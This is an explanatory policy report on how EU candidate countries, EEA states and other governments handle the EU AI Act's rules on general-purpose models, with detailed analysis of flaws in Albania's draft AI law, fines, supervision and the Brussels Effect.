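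Montenegro would join a system whose regulators have asked many questions but have yet to act on the answers. By 2028, when it hopes to become a member, the AI Office will have had its full powers for two years, and the OpenAI and Anthropic cases should have shown whether the office is willing to do more than send letters. Montenegro will still need its own authority for recruitment software, police cameras and the other systems that the AI Office leaves to national supervisors. If it is late in naming one, the Commission's record with current members suggests that Montenegro will get a reminder.

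## What have candidate countries done with the AI Act, and could they oversee a general-purpose model?

Albania appears to be the only candidate that has published a full copy of the AI Act as a draft law. The draft, from May 2026, includes the powers over general-purpose models that only the Commission holds inside the EU. If parliament passes it, an Albanian agency could demand a frontier developer's documents, test its model and order the model off the Albanian market, though the agency would have little means of making a foreign developer obey.

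### Strategies, working groups and one full draft

In July 2026 no country in the Western Balkans had a law on the use of AI tools, according to Shqipmedia's *Inteligjenca artificiale pa kontroll në Ballkanin Perëndimor* (2026). Some public institutions acknowledged that their staff used AI at work, and most had no clear rules on whether this was allowed. *Inteligjenca Artificiale në Ballkanin Perëndimor po zgjerohet* (2026), which draws on reporting by Radio Free Europe, describes administrations increasingly using AI without a complete legal framework. Much of what an AI authority would have to check is therefore already in use in ministries and town halls.

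| Country | AI law or plan |
|---|---|
| Montenegro | No AI law; digital chapter closed in 2024 |
| Albania | Full draft law, May 2026 |
| Moldova | White paper on data and AI, 2024 |
| Ukraine | Voluntary measures first, a law later |
| Serbia | Working group drafting a law since 2024 |
| North Macedonia | Began work on a strategy in 2021 |
| Kosovo | Readiness assessment, June 2026 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | No AI law |

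Montenegro is the candidate closest to membership, yet it had no AI law when the member states provisionally closed its chapter on digital policy and media, the one relevant to AI. They did so in December 2024, four months after the AI Act entered into force. They could reopen the chapter, but nothing suggests that they will do so over AI.

Serbia set up its working group in 2024 and in early 2025 adopted an AI strategy that runs to 2030. Any draft from the group must now wait for a new government. Serbia's draft data protection law, which has its own rules for high-risk AI, could reach parliament first. If both passed, an employer with a CV-sorting tool might have to comply with two laws and deal with two authorities.

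Ukraine chose to go slowly. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation published a roadmap in October 2023 under which companies first get help to prepare, through voluntary codes, a testing environment and a method for assessing a system's effects on human rights, and a law modelled on the AI Act follows. The ministry wanted to give a wartime technology industry time to adapt. The delay also has less effect because the Act exempts military AI, the kind that matters most to Ukraine at present.

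In June 2024, a member of Turkey's parliament submitted a bill that copied the EU's maximum fine for banned AI practices, 35 million or 7% of turnover. The bill set the fixed sum in liras instead of euros, which cut it to about €1 million.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Several candidates have also signed an AI treaty unrelated to joining the EU, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. Georgia and Moldova signed on the first day, and Montenegro and Ukraine followed. Albania signed on 15 June 2026, according to Armando Meta's report for the public broadcaster RTSH, *Ratifikimi i Konventës për Inteligjencën Artificiale* (2026). Twenty-one states and the EU had signed by September.

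The convention obliges governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI. States have more freedom in how they deal with private companies. The treaty sets no fines and no special duties for general-purpose models. Signing commits a government to very little until its parliament ratifies the treaty. Georgia signed, and its government still abandoned accession talks two months later.

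Albania's parliament debated ratifying the convention on 17 September. Iris Luarasi, the Socialist member who presented the bill, pointed out that the convention requires labels on AI-generated content, which Albanian law did not yet require. The draft AI law contains this requirement, so it cannot have been in force by then. She also said that independent monitoring had found 730 punitive or potentially violent comments about her in five days, some of them calling for hanging or shooting. Albanian politicians therefore have their own reasons to want AI rules, but these concern deepfakes and online abuse more than safety tests of frontier models.

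Luarasi also cited Article 26 of the convention, which requires an independent supervisory mechanism with adequate resources. Albania's draft AI law gives the central role to an agency that answers to the prime minister. If parliament ratified the convention and passed the draft unchanged, the law would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

### Copy now, wait, or select

Candidates have had to choose an approach without instructions, because the EU has no official guidance on how to adopt a regulation before accession. The accession method dates from a time when most EU law came as directives. Djordje Krivokapić and Nasir Muftić (2026), in *Transposing the EU Digital Acquis*, a paper released by the SHARE Foundation in June, try to fill the gap. A government has three main options:

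- It can copy the EU text into national law and apply it now.
- It can pass a stand-by act and use the years before accession to build the authorities.
- It can adopt selected parts that are useful at home, in a temporary law or through changes to existing ones.

Krivokapić and Muftić base their recommendations on who enforces an EU law, how much its subject matters to the country, and how soon the country expects to join. They think every candidate should adopt the GDPR in full because national authorities enforce it. They recommend doing very little about the Digital Markets Act, which the Commission alone enforces. National authorities enforce some parts of the AI Act, and the Commission alone enforces others.

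For the AI Act, they advise Montenegro and Albania to pass stand-by acts. Serbia, North Macedonia, Bosnia and Kosovo may wait ten years or more, and a law that is not in force protects nobody during that time. These four countries should instead work out which rules they lack, set up the institutions and then adopt parts of the Act temporarily. Ukraine and Moldova fall between the two groups. A stand-by act would not address their pressing problems with disinformation and foreign interference, but they have too few officials to apply everything at once.

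The paper firmly opposes copying the Commission's own functions. It gives three reasons when discussing the Digital Markets Act: "No national authority can replicate Commission-level regulatory functions", enforcement before accession has little effect at home, and the staff required would be out of proportion to the country's needs. All three apply equally to the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Any copied power would also lapse when the country joined the EU.

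One objection is that stand-by acts suit governments that would rather not enforce anything. A minister can point to a finished law while no authority opens a case for years, and the paper warns against "purely formal transposition". It proposes using the waiting years to build the authority. But an authority with no law to apply is easy to cut from a budget, and if a country announces a stand-by act and then hires nobody, its early compliance is only formal.

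### What Albania's draft copies

Krivokapić and Muftić recommend a stand-by act for the group of countries that includes Albania. A month earlier, Albania's government had already drafted a law that would instead enter into force 15 days after publication. According to *Relacion për projektligjin “Për Inteligjencën Artificiale”*, the explanatory report that accompanies the draft, it has 106 articles and 13 annexes and was written by AKSHI, the National Agency for Information Society, which runs the state's computer systems. The report has sections on the law's purpose, legality and expected effects, but it doesn't estimate what the law would cost or how many people would apply it.

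The government also published a table that compares each article of the AI Act with the Albanian text and rates how closely they match. In the provisions on general-purpose models, the drafters mostly replaced one institution with another.

| Power or duty | AI Act | Albania's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation above which a model counts as systemic-risk | 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations |
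| Body a provider must notify within two weeks | Commission | AKSHI |
| Body that designates further systemic-risk models | Commission | Council of Ministers |
| Body that can change the threshold | Commission | Council of Ministers |
| Place where a foreign provider needs a representative (Article 54) | EU | Albania |
| Body that can demand documents (Article 91) | Commission | "Competent authority" |
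| Body that can evaluate a model (Article 92) | AI Office | AKSHI, acting as the AI Office |
| Body that can order a model's withdrawal (Article 93) | Commission | "Competent authority" |

The government graded almost all of these rows "Fully compliant", which is true in the narrow sense that the wording matches. But no company in Albania trains models with anywhere near 10^25 operations, so the systemic-risk rules would apply only to foreign firms, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Before offering a model in Albania, each firm would have to appoint a representative there, who would have to keep the technical documentation for ten years. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they carry systemic risk.

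Some duties make little sense at this scale. A provider would have to assess and reduce systemic risks "at the level of the Republic of Albania". The danger of a model helping someone build a biological weapon would be the same in Tirana as in Paris, so a separate Albanian assessment would add nothing. AKSHI would also have to encourage a national code of practice, which providers could use to show that they comply. The draft does not recognise the European Code that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed. The Council of Ministers could make a code generally valid in Albania by a formal legal act. The EU took the equivalent power away from the Commission in July 2026, two months after the draft appeared.

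The grades are also too generous on some important provisions, including two that the government marked "Fully compliant". The AI Act exempts open-source AI systems from most of its rules, but not from the bans or the transparency duties. Albania's exemption keeps the bans but drops the reference to transparency, so an open-source deepfake generator could escape the labelling rule that Luarasi wanted. The EU's independent experts must also publish a declaration of interests, while Albania's would not have to.

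Elsewhere, the table omits the right of firms that build on a model to complain. It lists what such a complaint must contain, but where the right itself should appear, it repeats the previous paragraph about monitoring, probably because of a copying mistake. The published table also still includes a reviewer's comment asking how certain articles fit the rest of the draft.

A ministry lawyer could correct all this in a week or two, but it shows how little a "Fully compliant" grade proves. Officials in Brussels who rely on such tables to judge a candidate's progress would need to read them line by line.

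### Fines for model providers

Articles 91 and 92 of the Albanian draft require the authority to state the fines that apply under Article 101 when it asks a developer for documents or access to a model. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the fines for model providers, but in the Albanian draft it is a right of appeal that lets the company see the file, be heard, present evidence and go to court.

Article 99 of the draft does include a fine for model providers. An authority could impose it on a provider that breaks the law, withholds documents or gives misleading ones, ignores an order, or obstructs access to its model. The drafters moved the fines without updating the references to them. They also left outdated references elsewhere. Several articles let the Council of Ministers change technical rules by following a procedure in Article 99, which contains no such procedure.

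A court might well treat the wrong number as an obvious slip, but a developer's lawyers would still use it, because a formal demand that cites the company's right of appeal in place of a penalty is a weak start to a case.

| Who breaks the law | Maximum fine in the AI Act | Maximum fine in Albania's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 150 million lek (about €1.5 million) or 3% of annual turnover |
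| Private company, banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | No amount given |
| Public body, banned practice | Each member state decides | 15 million lek (about €150,000) |
| Public body, other breaches | Each member state decides | 7 million lek (about €70,000) |

Albania's version of the AI Act's fine for model providers leaves out the word "worldwide". If a court took "total annual turnover" to mean global revenue, a developer that earns €20 billion a year could be fined up to 3% of it, or €600 million. If the court counted only Albanian sales, the maximum would be the fixed sum of 150 million lek (about €1.5 million) unless the developer earned more than 5 billion lek (about €50 million) in Albania. Few if any AI developers can earn that much in a country of under three million people.

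The gap in the second row is worse. The draft lets authorities fine private companies but sets amounts only for model providers, such as OpenAI, and Albania could hardly enforce a fine against them. An Albanian employer that used banned emotion-recognition software on its staff would face an unspecified fine, which a judge could easily strike down. The government would have to set the missing amounts in later rules.

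### If a foreign developer ignored a request

If the law were in force and AKSHI wrote to a developer in California for the records of a new model's safety tests, the developer might have no representative in Albania to receive the letter. Serbia's data protection law has a similar requirement to appoint a representative, and drug companies have done so more readily than online platforms.

If the developer did reply, it could first question whether the sender had the authority to demand documents. Article 88 gives the Council of Ministers exclusive power over general-purpose models and requires it to delegate the work to an "AI Office". Article 91 gives the right to demand documents to the "competent authority", but the draft names four competent authorities: AKSHI, the data protection commissioner, a market surveillance authority that the government has yet to choose, and the body that approves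 certifiers. The AI Act avoids this problem because the EU's AI Office is part of the Commission.

The regulator could fine a developer that did not respond, and an appeal would not suspend the fine unless a court ordered it. But Ukraine could not collect its fine from Gazprom, which owned little in the country, and most AI developers own nothing in Albania.

The remaining step would be an order to withdraw the model, which the government could try to enforce by having internet providers block the developer's website, as it did with TikTok in 2025. A general-purpose model is harder to block than a social network because it reaches users inside other companies' products, such as a bank's customer service or a phone's operating system, and internet providers cannot easily tell which model is answering. A block could also disrupt the state's own virtual assistant, Diella, which reportedly runs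 on an OpenAI model hosted by Microsoft. The government blocked TikTok two months before a general election, which gives Albanians another reason to worry about ministers who can decide by themselves that a chatbot is a systemic risk.

Developers could also reasonably refuse on security grounds. In July 2022, hackers whom Albania and its allies linked to Iran broke into the Albanian government's computer systems and took public services offline. A developer with a legal duty in the EU to protect its models against theft would hesitate to send test records to the agency that runs those systems. It would hesitate even more to send source code, which Article 92 would let the authority request.

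A developer would still be more likely to send Albania its documents than to defy the law openly. If it sells in the EU, it has already written most of them, and sending a copy to Tirana would take little effort. Albania would then have the same documents as the AI Office, but not the roughly 40 specialists who read them in Brussels. The documents would have existed without the Albanian law, so the copied rules would have changed nothing on the behaviour test.

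### AKSHI as supervisor

AKSHI would be a poor judge of the government's own AI. It reports to the prime minister, buys much of the government's information technology, and builds and runs e-Albania, the portal through which citizens obtain most public services. The draft would make AKSHI the coordinating authority for AI law while keeping it in charge of the state infrastructure that supports AI systems. Its director would also chair the national AI board and have a vote, whereas the EU's AI Office attends the equivalent board without voting.

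The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially and to have enough money and qualified staff. The draft's article on authorities replaces both requirements with lists of who does what. The government graded the draft "Partially compliant" on independence, one of the few gaps it admitted.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual "minister" built by AKSHI that was meant to keep corruption out of public tenders. Three months later a court placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. House arrest is not a conviction, and the case concerned procurement, so it is not evidence of how well the agency's engineers would supervise AI. But an AI supervisor has to tell ministers and large suppliers things they do not want to hear, and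 an agency under investigation over its dealings with suppliers would start with little authority.

AKSHI would share supervision with two other authorities. A separate market surveillance authority could inspect companies and ask for access to their algorithms. The data protection commissioner would keep its own powers and could impose sanctions under the AI law. The draft also lets authorities fine public bodies, but the money would move from one public account to another. The same article bars any measure that disturbs the normal work of the institution concerned, and a police force could argue that losing its cameras would do so.

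Albania could have given the commissioner the lead role and AKSHI a supporting one. The commissioner has few engineers, but an authority can hire or borrow engineers more easily than it can become independent of the prime minister.

### What Albania would gain by copying early

Parliament does not appear to have passed the draft, and the government does not appear to have issued a corrected version. In mid-November, *Miratohen tre projektligjet kyçe për kriptoasetet, sigurinë detare dhe strehimin social* (Armando Meta, 2026) reported the approval of three bills described as key, on crypto-assets, maritime safety and social housing. The AI law was not one of them. RTSH reported the same day that the EU had proposed to start drafting Albania's accession treaty, although the country had closed only four chapters.

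That leaves little time for the rules on general-purpose models. If parliament passed the law in January 2027, the Council of Ministers would have six months from its entry into force, until about August 2027, to adopt the detailed rules. Model providers would then have another twelve months to comply, until about August 2028. Albania hopes to join the EU in 2029, so it would have powers over these models for between a few months and a year and a half before joining.

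On accession day, Albania's Article 104 would repeal the provisions that copy directly applicable EU rules and keep those on authorities, procedures and national registers. This is the right approach, and many copied laws lack such a clause. But the government would have six months after accession to publish a list of which provisions were repealed and which remained, and until then companies could not be sure which articles still applied. The list should be ready before accession. Otherwise companies may not know whether the clause giving ministers power over model providers is a copied rule or a rule on authorities, though EU law would override that clause in either case.

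The case for copying early is stronger for ordinary AI systems. An authority that starts in 2027 could have handled complaints, lost some court cases and learned from them by the time Albania joins. Serbia's data protection office took years to become competent at inspections, and it could not have learned the job from a stand-by act. A law in force also gives an authority grounds to ask for funding, and gives lawyers and engineers a reason to apply for jobs there. People rejected by software for a job or a benefit would also have a right to an explanation two years sooner.

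The Commission can easily record Albania's complete draft, with its column of "Fully compliant" grades, as progress, which helps a government that wants to close chapters quickly. But Montenegro closed the same chapter with no AI law, so the draft is a less useful signal to Brussels than the Albanian government may think. It could even mislead officials there if they took copied powers over frontier models as evidence that someone in Albania could use them.

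Albania gains almost no practice in overseeing general-purpose models, because officials don't learn to evaluate a frontier model by being notified that its training passed 10^25 operations. Albania would do better to adopt the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for high-risk systems, and to cut the chapter on general-purpose models down to what a small country can use. The law could accept a provider's compliance with the EU rules as sufficient, recognise its EU representative, and require it to send Albania copies of public documents such as the training-data summary.

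Albania would then need access to what the AI Office finds. The AI Act already lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the Union if they have a confidentiality agreement. Krivokapić and Muftić propose broader bilateral agreements that would bring each Western Balkan country into parts of the EU's digital supervision, with benefits the EU could suspend if the country stopped applying the rules. They base the proposal on the Commission's 2026 recommendation to negotiate such agreements on mobile roaming. Under a similar agreement on AI, Albania would not need to copy Article 92 into its own law, and its authority would learn from the people who evaluate general-purpose models.

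A small authority could test models in its country's language better than Brussels could. Developers test their models mostly in English and other large languages, and researchers have found that safeguards often weaken in languages with little text online. A few Albanian speakers with ordinary paid access could check every few months whether a chatbot refuses the same requests in Albanian as in English, and whether it gives correct information about Albanian elections. They would not need the power to demand anything from the developer, and they could send their findings to the AI Office and the developer, or publish them.

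## Does trade carry the AI rules to countries that are not joining?

Most countries will never join the EU, so the accession bargain gives their governments no reason to copy the AI Act, but trade might. In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the EU's "unilateral power to regulate global markets" (quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*).

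The Brussels Effect takes two forms. Firms that must meet EU rules in Europe may follow them everywhere, because one version of a product is cheaper than two (the de facto effect). Governments may also copy the rules, for example because exporters who already comply want their competitors at home to bear the same cost (the de jure effect). Privacy Laws & Business distinguishes both from a law that itself applies across borders. An American developer that follows the AI Act in Germany is only obeying the law there, but following the same rules in Kenya or Japan would be an example of the Brussels Effect.

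### Five conditions, applied to a model

Bradford expects firms to take EU rules abroad only where five conditions all hold. For general-purpose models, two hold fairly well and three hold in part.

| Condition | General-purpose models |
|---|---|
| A large market | Holds. The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers. |
| Capacity to write and enforce rules | Holds in part. The fines are large and the Code of Practice is detailed, but the AI Office has few specialists. |
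| Strict rules | Mostly holds. China controls what chatbots may say more tightly, but Chapter V asks more about severe risks. |
| Targets that cannot move away | Holds in part. The duties follow the users, so moving a head office does not help, but a developer can keep a model out of Europe. |
| Products too costly to split by market | Holds for training, but hardly at all for filters, notices and paperwork. |

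The last condition largely decides which duties travel. A developer that wants to stay in the EU will apply a rule everywhere when

cost of following the rule outside the EU < cost of keeping two versions

Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs €500 million to train. Leaving out material whose owners have opted out of data mining makes it slightly worse, and the developer loses €20 million in sales outside the EU. Training a second model would cost far more than that, so the developer sells the European one everywhere. A notice telling users they are talking to a machine might cost the developer €1 million abroad, but switching it off country by country would cost perhaps €50,000, so the developer will show it only where required.

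Some duties in Chapter V, such as safety tests, protection against theft and the choice of training data, concern the model itself, and one model usually serves the whole world. Others require developers to give technical documentation and incident reports to the Commission, and information to firms that build on the model. Developers can limit these to Europe. A user in Nairobi may benefit from a test that a developer ran because of EU law, but the Kenyan government has no right to see the results.

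Developers also shape much of a model's behaviour after the main training run, and making a separate European version at that stage would cost far less than €500 million. A model is therefore easier to split by market than the price of training suggests.

### Have developers treated Europe differently?

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), published three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, applied Bradford's conditions to the Commission's draft of the Act. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected firms to sell some EU-compliant products worldwide, especially high-risk systems from large American companies. They thought this was most likely for products such as medical devices, some legal software and some systems for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, because firms already build credit-scoring systems for regional markets.

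High-risk systems made up an estimated 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market. The Commission estimated the cost of the rules at 6% to 10% of the investment in such a system, while an earlier study it had ordered estimated up to 17%. At that cost, a firm might well want to keep a cheaper version for other markets. Alex Engler's Brookings paper *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, forecast only a limited Brussels Effect. Engler expected the rules to spread through AI built into international online platforms, but much less through software that firms adapt to local customers.

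Nobody can yet say who was right about high-risk systems, because the duties for them do not start until December 2027. Siegmann and Anderljung also made a more cautious prediction that we can begin to check. They thought foundation models, now called general-purpose models, might show the effect too, because developers would want products built on their models to satisfy EU rules by default. The draft did not yet cover these models.

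OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell largely the same models in Europe as elsewhere, and each publishes one set of safety documents worldwide. But much of this practice is older than the Act's rules on models, which applied only from August 2025. Anthropic published its first policy on severe risks in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Practice was uneven before the rules applied. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, a summary of how it had tested the model, only some weeks later, after criticism.

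California is also more responsible than the EU for the safety documents that AI developers publish, which people in countries such as Kenya can read. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers send full safety reports to the AI Office, but publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the Californian law in December 2025.

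Some companies have released products late in Europe or kept them out altogether.

| Product | Release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | May 2023 in most countries | July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's data protection authority |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Dispute over training on users' posts |
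| Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | Licence excludes EU users and firms | Meta called European regulation unpredictable |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Not stated |

All five cases date from before the rules on general-purpose models in Chapter V applied, so those rules did not directly cause them, although Meta may have had the coming rules in mind. Privacy law and the Digital Markets Act explain more. The launch of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's feature for medical questions, in January 2026 also suggests that privacy law matters more than the AI Act, because OpenAI left out the United Kingdom and Switzerland as well as the EU, and those two countries have strict privacy laws but no AI Act.

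During these delays, firms treated Europe as a separate market, at least for a few months, rather than giving everyone the European version as the Brussels Effect predicts. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes American firms that challenged EU rules in court and others that redesigned only the services they offer in Europe.

Filters are particularly easy to vary by country. In January 2026 users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. After many governments protested, X restricted the editing of real people's pictures for everyone, but it blocked the creation of some other sexualised images only in countries where they were illegal. A country with no such law cannot assume that the EU's new ban on "nudification" apps will protect its citizens.

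Company disclosures are the best evidence that trade does carry the rules beyond the EU. The Thomson Reuters Foundation collected data on 2,973 companies worldwide, and 47% of those that cited the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). The foundation called the effect visible but "not yet broad-based", and strongest where firms had the most to gain from aligning with the EU.

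This finding is weaker evidence of a Brussels Effect than it sounds, because many of the foreign firms presumably sell in Europe and have to follow the Act there anyway. A company can also cite a law in its annual report without changing anything for its customers in other countries. To detect a Brussels Effect, the foundation would have to compare what the same firm does inside and outside the EU.

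### What other governments have copied

Siegmann and Anderljung thought countries with strong trade ties to the EU were most likely to model their laws on the Act, since incompatible rules would make trade harder. They also expected more copying in China than in the United States.

Two of the EU's closest trading partners, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, have so far not copied the AI Act. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided against copying it and chose instead to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and change existing laws sector by sector. The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Exporters in both countries have to follow the Act for sales to the EU anyway, so copying it would only add costs at home. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025 but has not passed a general AI law. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank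 CEPA, concludes that few countries have copied the Act. Canada's bill, one of the closest matches, lapsed when the prime minister suspended parliament in January 2025.

South Korea has the most comparable law in force. Moore, in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, notes that it took effect on 22 January 2026, covers some conduct abroad, and leaves much technical detail to science ministry decrees. The next table compares it with Chapter V, California's frontier-model law and the bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024.

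| | EU, Chapter V | South Korea | California | Brazil's Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | Not yet law at the end of 2025 |
| Training operations that trigger the heaviest duties | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | No fixed number |
| Duty to assess severe risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | No | In a separate law | Yes |
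| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 30 million won (under €20,000) | $1 million per violation | 2% of turnover in Brazil, up to 50 million reais (about €8 million) |

South Korea followed the EU in placing special duties on developers of the most powerful models, who must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the ministry. Large foreign providers must also name a local representative, as they do in the EU. Parliament left out the EU's bans on certain practices, its copyright duties and its large fines. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is more than 30,000 times the Korean one. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in late January 2027.

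Brazil's bill is closer to the European text. It would ban some uses, put duties on high-risk systems and require developers of general-purpose models to document their tests. It would go beyond the EU rules by making developers pay rightsholders for protected works used in training. But CEPA notes that industry pressure had already weakened some of the high-risk provisions, and the lower house had not voted on the bill by the end of 2025.

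Kazakhstan and Vietnam show that the Act's outline is easier to copy than its supervision. Kazakhstan's law, in force since January 2026, bans social scoring and manipulative AI in terms close to the EU's and requires labels on synthetic content. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, sorts AI systems into risk levels. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance. Both laws deal mainly with systems and their uses, and neither country has a body like the AI Office with the staff to evaluate a frontier model.

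California's law resembles Chapter V in substance more closely than any of these do, because it covers the same companies and the same severe risks. A large developer must publish how it manages the risk of a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within a day if lives are in immediate danger, and it may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The state cannot demand access to the model or order its withdrawal, and the law has no copyright chapter.

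The similarity does not prove that California's legislature copied the EU. California's threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an order that President Biden signed in 2023, before the EU had agreed its final text, and South Korea chose the American figure over the European one. Legislators in all three places also drew on the same policies that developers had written for themselves. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the expectation that the Act will set the global standard with a view of it as one approach among several, whose makers learn from each other. The second view fits this evidence better.

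None of these laws has a visible enforcement record for models. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company had promised in its own framework. OpenAI disputed this, and the state's attorney general does not appear to have announced a penalty.

Some critics would welcome the lack of copying. In 2022 Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, said that EU standards "tend to become global standards". *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation of technology, quotes this as evidence of an ambition that holds poorer countries back. The criticism has some merit when a small country copies rules that it cannot apply. But the governments above were selective, and most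 adopted the parts that cost local firms least.

### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are not EU members, but they belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which gives them access to most of the single market and legally requires them to adopt its rules in return. A new EU law binds them only after a joint committee of the EU and the three countries adds it to the EEA Agreement, with any necessary changes (called adaptations).

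By late 2026 the EEA Joint Committee had not added the AI Act to the EEA Agreement. In a December 2024 note, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, the Norwegian government called the Act relevant to the EEA and promised quick adoption so that Norwegian firms would face the same rules as their competitors. The government published a draft law in 2025 and planned to have it in force by late summer 2026. It now hopes to send a bill to parliament in spring 2027, depending partly on the talks with the EU, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). The duties to label deepfakes and identify chatbots, which have applied in the EU since August, do not apply in Norway, though Norwegian firms must follow them for systems used in the EU. Liechtenstein is also waiting for the committee's decision, according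 to Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide*.

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, went through a similar process faster. The committee added it in July 2018, 26 months after its adoption and two months after it began to apply in the EU. The AI Act has already taken 30 months.

Supervising general-purpose models is one difficulty, because Norway has not given the EU the power to issue binding decisions to Norwegian companies, so the Commission normally cannot do so. According to the government's note on Europalov, this part of the Act needs an adaptation. The usual solution is to give the Commission's role to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, a body in Brussels that enforces EEA law in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

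This would work in principle, but the EFTA authority would need its own experts or have to rely on the AI Office's. A sensible adaptation would let the AI Office investigate and have the EFTA authority issue matching decisions for the three countries. The EEA already does something similar for some financial supervision, where the EFTA authority bases its decisions on drafts from the EU's specialist agencies.

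Norwegian officials do not expect to supervise general-purpose models directly. According to Europalov, the Commission's procedural rules for evaluating these models and fining their providers give national authorities no new tasks. Nkom (2025), the communications regulator that would coordinate AI supervision in Norway, expected to reach the models only indirectly. If a company built a language model into a recruitment tool, for example, Nkom could check the tool against the high-risk rules. Nav, the state welfare agency, told the government it was unclear how the supervision and penalty rules would affect general-purpose models developed in Norway.

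Nkom also doubted that many separate authorities could each hire AI specialists, and suggested that it should employ more of them itself, at least at first. It planned to begin with guidance rather than fines. Montenegro and Albania have more reason to worry about finding enough experts than Norway, a rich country with five and a half million people and a well-regarded civil service.

For now, the AI Act gives a Norwegian user of ChatGPT no more protection than a Serbian one. That should change once the committee decides, and data protection shows how large the difference could be. In July 2023 Norway's data protection authority temporarily banned Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertising in Norway, and from August it fined the company 1 million kroner (about €90,000) a day. Norway then took the case to the European Data Protection Board, which in October told Ireland to ban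 the practice in all 30 EEA countries. Norway could do this from outside the EU because its authority belonged to the same network as Ireland's.

The EU can apply pressure through the EEA Agreement, which provides for suspending the affected part if the two sides cannot agree on adding a law within a set period. Firms could then lose access to the EU market. The EU has never suspended any part of the agreement, but it has complained more loudly this year. Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard* reports that a Commission official warned all three countries about their backlog of EU laws. The warning came a few weeks after Icelanders voted against pursuing talks on full membership.

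### What trade agreements ask for

The EU could use trade agreements to spread its AI rules to countries that are not joining, but so far it hardly has. Its digital trade agreement with Singapore, signed in May 2025, covers matters such as data flows, electronic contracts and spam, but does not require Singapore to pass an AI law. The trade agreement the EU signed with Brazil and its neighbours in January 2026 does not require them to pass one either.

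A common trade clause could make the AI rules harder to copy. The EU's agreement with the United Kingdom stops either side from demanding the source code of the other's software, with exceptions for courts, competition cases and some safety regulators. A partner that copied the AI Office's power to request a model's source code would have to fit that power into such an exception.

The AI Act also has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions, so a country that copies it does not get easier access to the EU market for its AI products. The closest provision, Article 39, allows testing bodies in a partner country to certify high-risk systems for the EU market if an agreement provides for it. That would save exporters some time and money, but approval depends on the quality of the testing body rather than on the country's AI law.

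In the external incentives model, the reward for copying Chapter V is close to zero. A government with no prospect of EU membership will adopt such rules only if it wants them for its own reasons, or if no other power gives it a reason to refuse.

### Pressure from Washington and delay in Brussels

The United States has been giving such reasons. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations burden American companies. That April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the Code of Practice. In an August joint statement, the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without naming the AI Act. In December the US trade representative threatened measures against European companies, naming SAP and Spotify among others, if the EU kept enforcing its digital rules against American ones.

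The United States has put similar pressure on countries that might copy those rules. In July 2025 it opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covers digital trade, and in November South Korea promised not to discriminate against American firms in its laws on online platforms. Neither step was about an AI law, but both governments learned that digital regulation can affect their exports to the United States.

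American objections are also commercial. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that the Act falls mainly on American companies because they supply most of the models and systems Europeans use, and that the costs and possible fines could discourage investment and weaken the United States against China. American firms do bear most of the burden of Chapter V, but this is because of their market share. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and the French company Mistral have the same duties when they sell in Europe. If compliance cost as much as Nagrath fears, developers would probably also have kept more of their models out of Europe.

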